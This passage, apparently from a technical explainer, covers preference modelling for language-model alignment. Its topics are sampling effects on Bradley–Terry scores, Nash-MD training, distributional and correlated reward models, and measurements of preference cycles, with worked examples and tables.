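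In the example by Shapira and colleagues, the raters saw *b* most often. The last two columns show what happens if they see all four answers equally often and their preferences stay the same.

| Answer | Share of samples | Average win rate | Score | Win rate, equal shares | Score, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 10% | 43% | −0.27 | 38% | −0.49 |
| *b* | 50% | 51% | 0.02 | 59% | 0.36 |
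| *c* | 30% | 54% | 0.15 | 45% | −0.22 |
| *d* | 10% | 43% | −0.28 | 58% | 0.35 |

Answer *d* moves from last place to almost first because a larger share of its comparisons are now with *c* and *a*, which it usually beats, and a smaller share with *b*. A model of pairwise preference avoids this problem in principle, since the probability that people prefer *d* to *c* does not depend on how often they are asked to compare them. With limited data, the model will still be less accurate on pairs that rarely appear.

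The dependence matters most when engineers collect new comparisons as the policy changes. The first set of scores favours *c*, so the policy writes *c* more often. Answer *d* has the best win rate against a sample that is mostly *c*, so the policy moves to *d*. Answer *b* then has the best win rate, and once the policy moves to *b*, *c* does again. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves, for a cycle of three answers, that repeated rounds of IPO can oscillate this way and never settle. To prevent this, it suggests sampling fewer answers from the current policy and tying the policy more closely to a fixed reference model.

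### Training towards the equilibrium

A policy that trains against itself can also circle around the equilibrium. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, therefore uses an opponent $\tilde\pi_t$ that is partly the current policy and partly the initial model $\mu$. It multiplies the two models' probabilities, each raised to a power that sets its weight, and rescales the result. The update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)},$$

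so an answer becomes more likely the more often it beats the opponent. The game includes a KL penalty of strength $\tau$, which guarantees a single equilibrium. After $T$ steps, the policy is within $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$ nats of it. Older methods often need to store many past policies, whereas this one needs only the current and initial models.

The proof covers exact updates to a table of probabilities. For language models, the researchers used a simpler version with one gradient step at a time and an opponent that mixes the two models token by token. The guarantee is also loose, since with their experiment's $\tau$ of 0.008 and 10,000 steps, it would only put the policy within 12.5 nats of the equilibrium.

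The method was tested on the Reddit summaries from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. A preference model and a reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, were trained on the same 92,820 comparisons. At their best, the preference model matched about 78% of the human choices in the test set and the reward model about 76%, so giving the model both summaries together helped only slightly.

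The researchers then trained policies with both models and had a larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, compare the summaries. The table shows how often PaLM 2 Large chose the Nash-trained policy's summary over one from the policy trained on the reward model.

| Weight of the initial model in the opponent | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (the policy plays itself) | 49% |
| 0.125 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 52% |
| 0.375 | 56% |
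| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.625 | 44% |
| 0.75 | 28% |
| 1 (the opponent never changes) | 15% |

An opponent that stays close to the initial model is too easy to beat, so the policy learns less from it. The best result is the highest of eight settings, and the results around it are uneven, so a few points could be due to chance. No humans judged the policies, and the methods used different learned models and penalties. Munos and colleagues say a fair comparison is difficult and do not claim their method is better.

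Pairwise models also need more computation when there are many answers to choose from. A reward model scores 64 answers in 64 passes, while comparing every pair takes 2,016. A network could represent cycles without a separate pass for each pair by giving each answer two numbers, $(u, v)$, and using $u_A v_B - v_A u_B$ as the log-odds that A beats B. Three answers spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 would then each beat the next 70% of the time, and the network would still process each answer only once.

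### A spread of scores for each answer

A Nash policy does not help a minority with strong preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) gives the example of low-income students who need to hear about Pell Grants, a form of US financial aid. Suppose an explanation of the grants is worth 10 points to the 20% of students who qualify and −1 point to everyone else, whose time it wastes. Its average value is then 1.2 points. But 80% of students prefer an answer without it, so that answer gets the higher Bradley–Terry score, and the Nash policy always gives that answer.

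They show that fitting scores to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average win rate from the previous part. This ranking gives too little weight to extreme preferences, because an answer that someone likes and one that the same person desperately needs both win nearly every comparison.

Their alternative is to predict a distribution of scores for each answer, so that the model can represent differences between raters that the data do not record. If the scores are independent and normal, with means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ and standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$, then

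$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right).$$

This is Thurstone's model with a separate spread for each answer. Suppose a good answer has a mean of 1 and a bad one a mean of −1, both with a spread of 0.5. A third answer divides raters, with a mean of 0 and a spread of 3. The good answer beats the divisive one 63% of the time, and the divisive one beats the bad one equally often. From those rates, a Bradley–Terry model would predict that the good answer beats the bad one 74% of the time, but in this example it does so 99.8% of the time.

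Cycles still can't occur under the formula for normal scores, because the answer with the higher mean always wins more than half of its comparisons with the other. Distributions with other shapes can produce cycles. In an example from Munos and colleagues, each of three answers has its score drawn at random from its own set: {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} and {3, 5, 7}, respectively. The first answer then beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9.

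A policy cannot maximise a distribution, so the designer still has to choose a single number to summarise it. Using the mean favours answers that do well on average, while using a low percentile avoids answers that some raters strongly dislike. The distribution also cannot supply information that the comparisons leave out. In the grant example, 20% of students choose the explanation whether it is worth 10 points to them or 2, so engineers would need ratings or further comparisons to find out how much it matters to them.

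### Correlated scores and the best of three

Independent distributions also cannot capture that someone who likes one funny answer will probably like another. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) models the scores of all the answers as jointly normal and correlated. A person's earlier choices can then help predict later ones, which the Bradley–Terry model's independent noise does not allow.

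They prove that no number of pairwise comparisons can determine these correlations. In the simplest case, every answer has the same mean, and raters split evenly on each pair whatever the correlations are. If raters instead choose the best of three answers, their choices determine all the means and correlations, up to shifts and rescalings that never affect a choice.

In one example, answers A, B and C have equal means and equal spreads. A is independent of the other two, while B and C resemble each other.

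| Correlation between B and C | Every pair | A is best of three | B is best | C is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50–50 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 50–50 | 43% | 29% | 29% |
| 1 | 50–50 | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The last row covers near-identical answers, which the Bradley–Terry model handles badly. Ziegler and colleagues collected choices among four answers, which could in principle contain information about correlations between answers, but their Plackett–Luce formula has no correlation parameters to fit.

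Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also give an efficient estimator that examines only roughly $n^2$ groups of three for $n$ answers, and they report better personalisation on several real datasets. The theory assumes a fixed list of answers, whereas a chatbot can always write a new one. Jointly normal scores cannot produce a cycle, just as independent normal scores cannot. The rankings of the three raters at the start do amount to correlated scores, but those scores are not jointly normal.

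### How often cycles occur

Preference cycles may be rare enough in practice to justify using the Bradley–Terry model. Most measurements of how often they occur use language models as judges, so they are only indirect evidence about people.

| Source | Judge | Triples that form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), long answers to questions | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| | Llama-4 | 12.2% |
| | Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% |
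| *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), two general datasets | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 10.8% |

A judge that tossed a coin for each pair among three answers would produce a cycle 25% of the time. Even a judge that followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly would produce one 12.7% of the time through random error, if the answers' scores were one point apart and it compared each pair once. Rates like those in the table therefore don't show that the model is wrong. To tell real cycles from noise, researchers would have to collect many judgements of each pair and check whether the majority preferences form a cycle.

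*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) concludes that most observed cycles are noise, because removing them from the data improved answer selection, model ranking and instruction tuning. This is reasonable evidence about model judges but weaker evidence about a divided population, where removing a cycle means overruling one of the majorities. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) created cycles deliberately by judging, for example, one pair of answers on honesty and the next on helpfulness. Data built this way can show whether a model can represent a cycle, but not whether it will often need to.

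Cycles may not affect which answer is best. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) examined groups of 64 answers using a matrix of pairwise preferences. In 73.8% of the groups, the answer with the highest average win rate also beat every other answer individually, so the Nash policy would always choose it. A reward model that ranks this answer first would make the same choice with much less computation. In the other 26.2%, the answer with the highest average win rate did not beat every other answer, and the choice of method could change the result.
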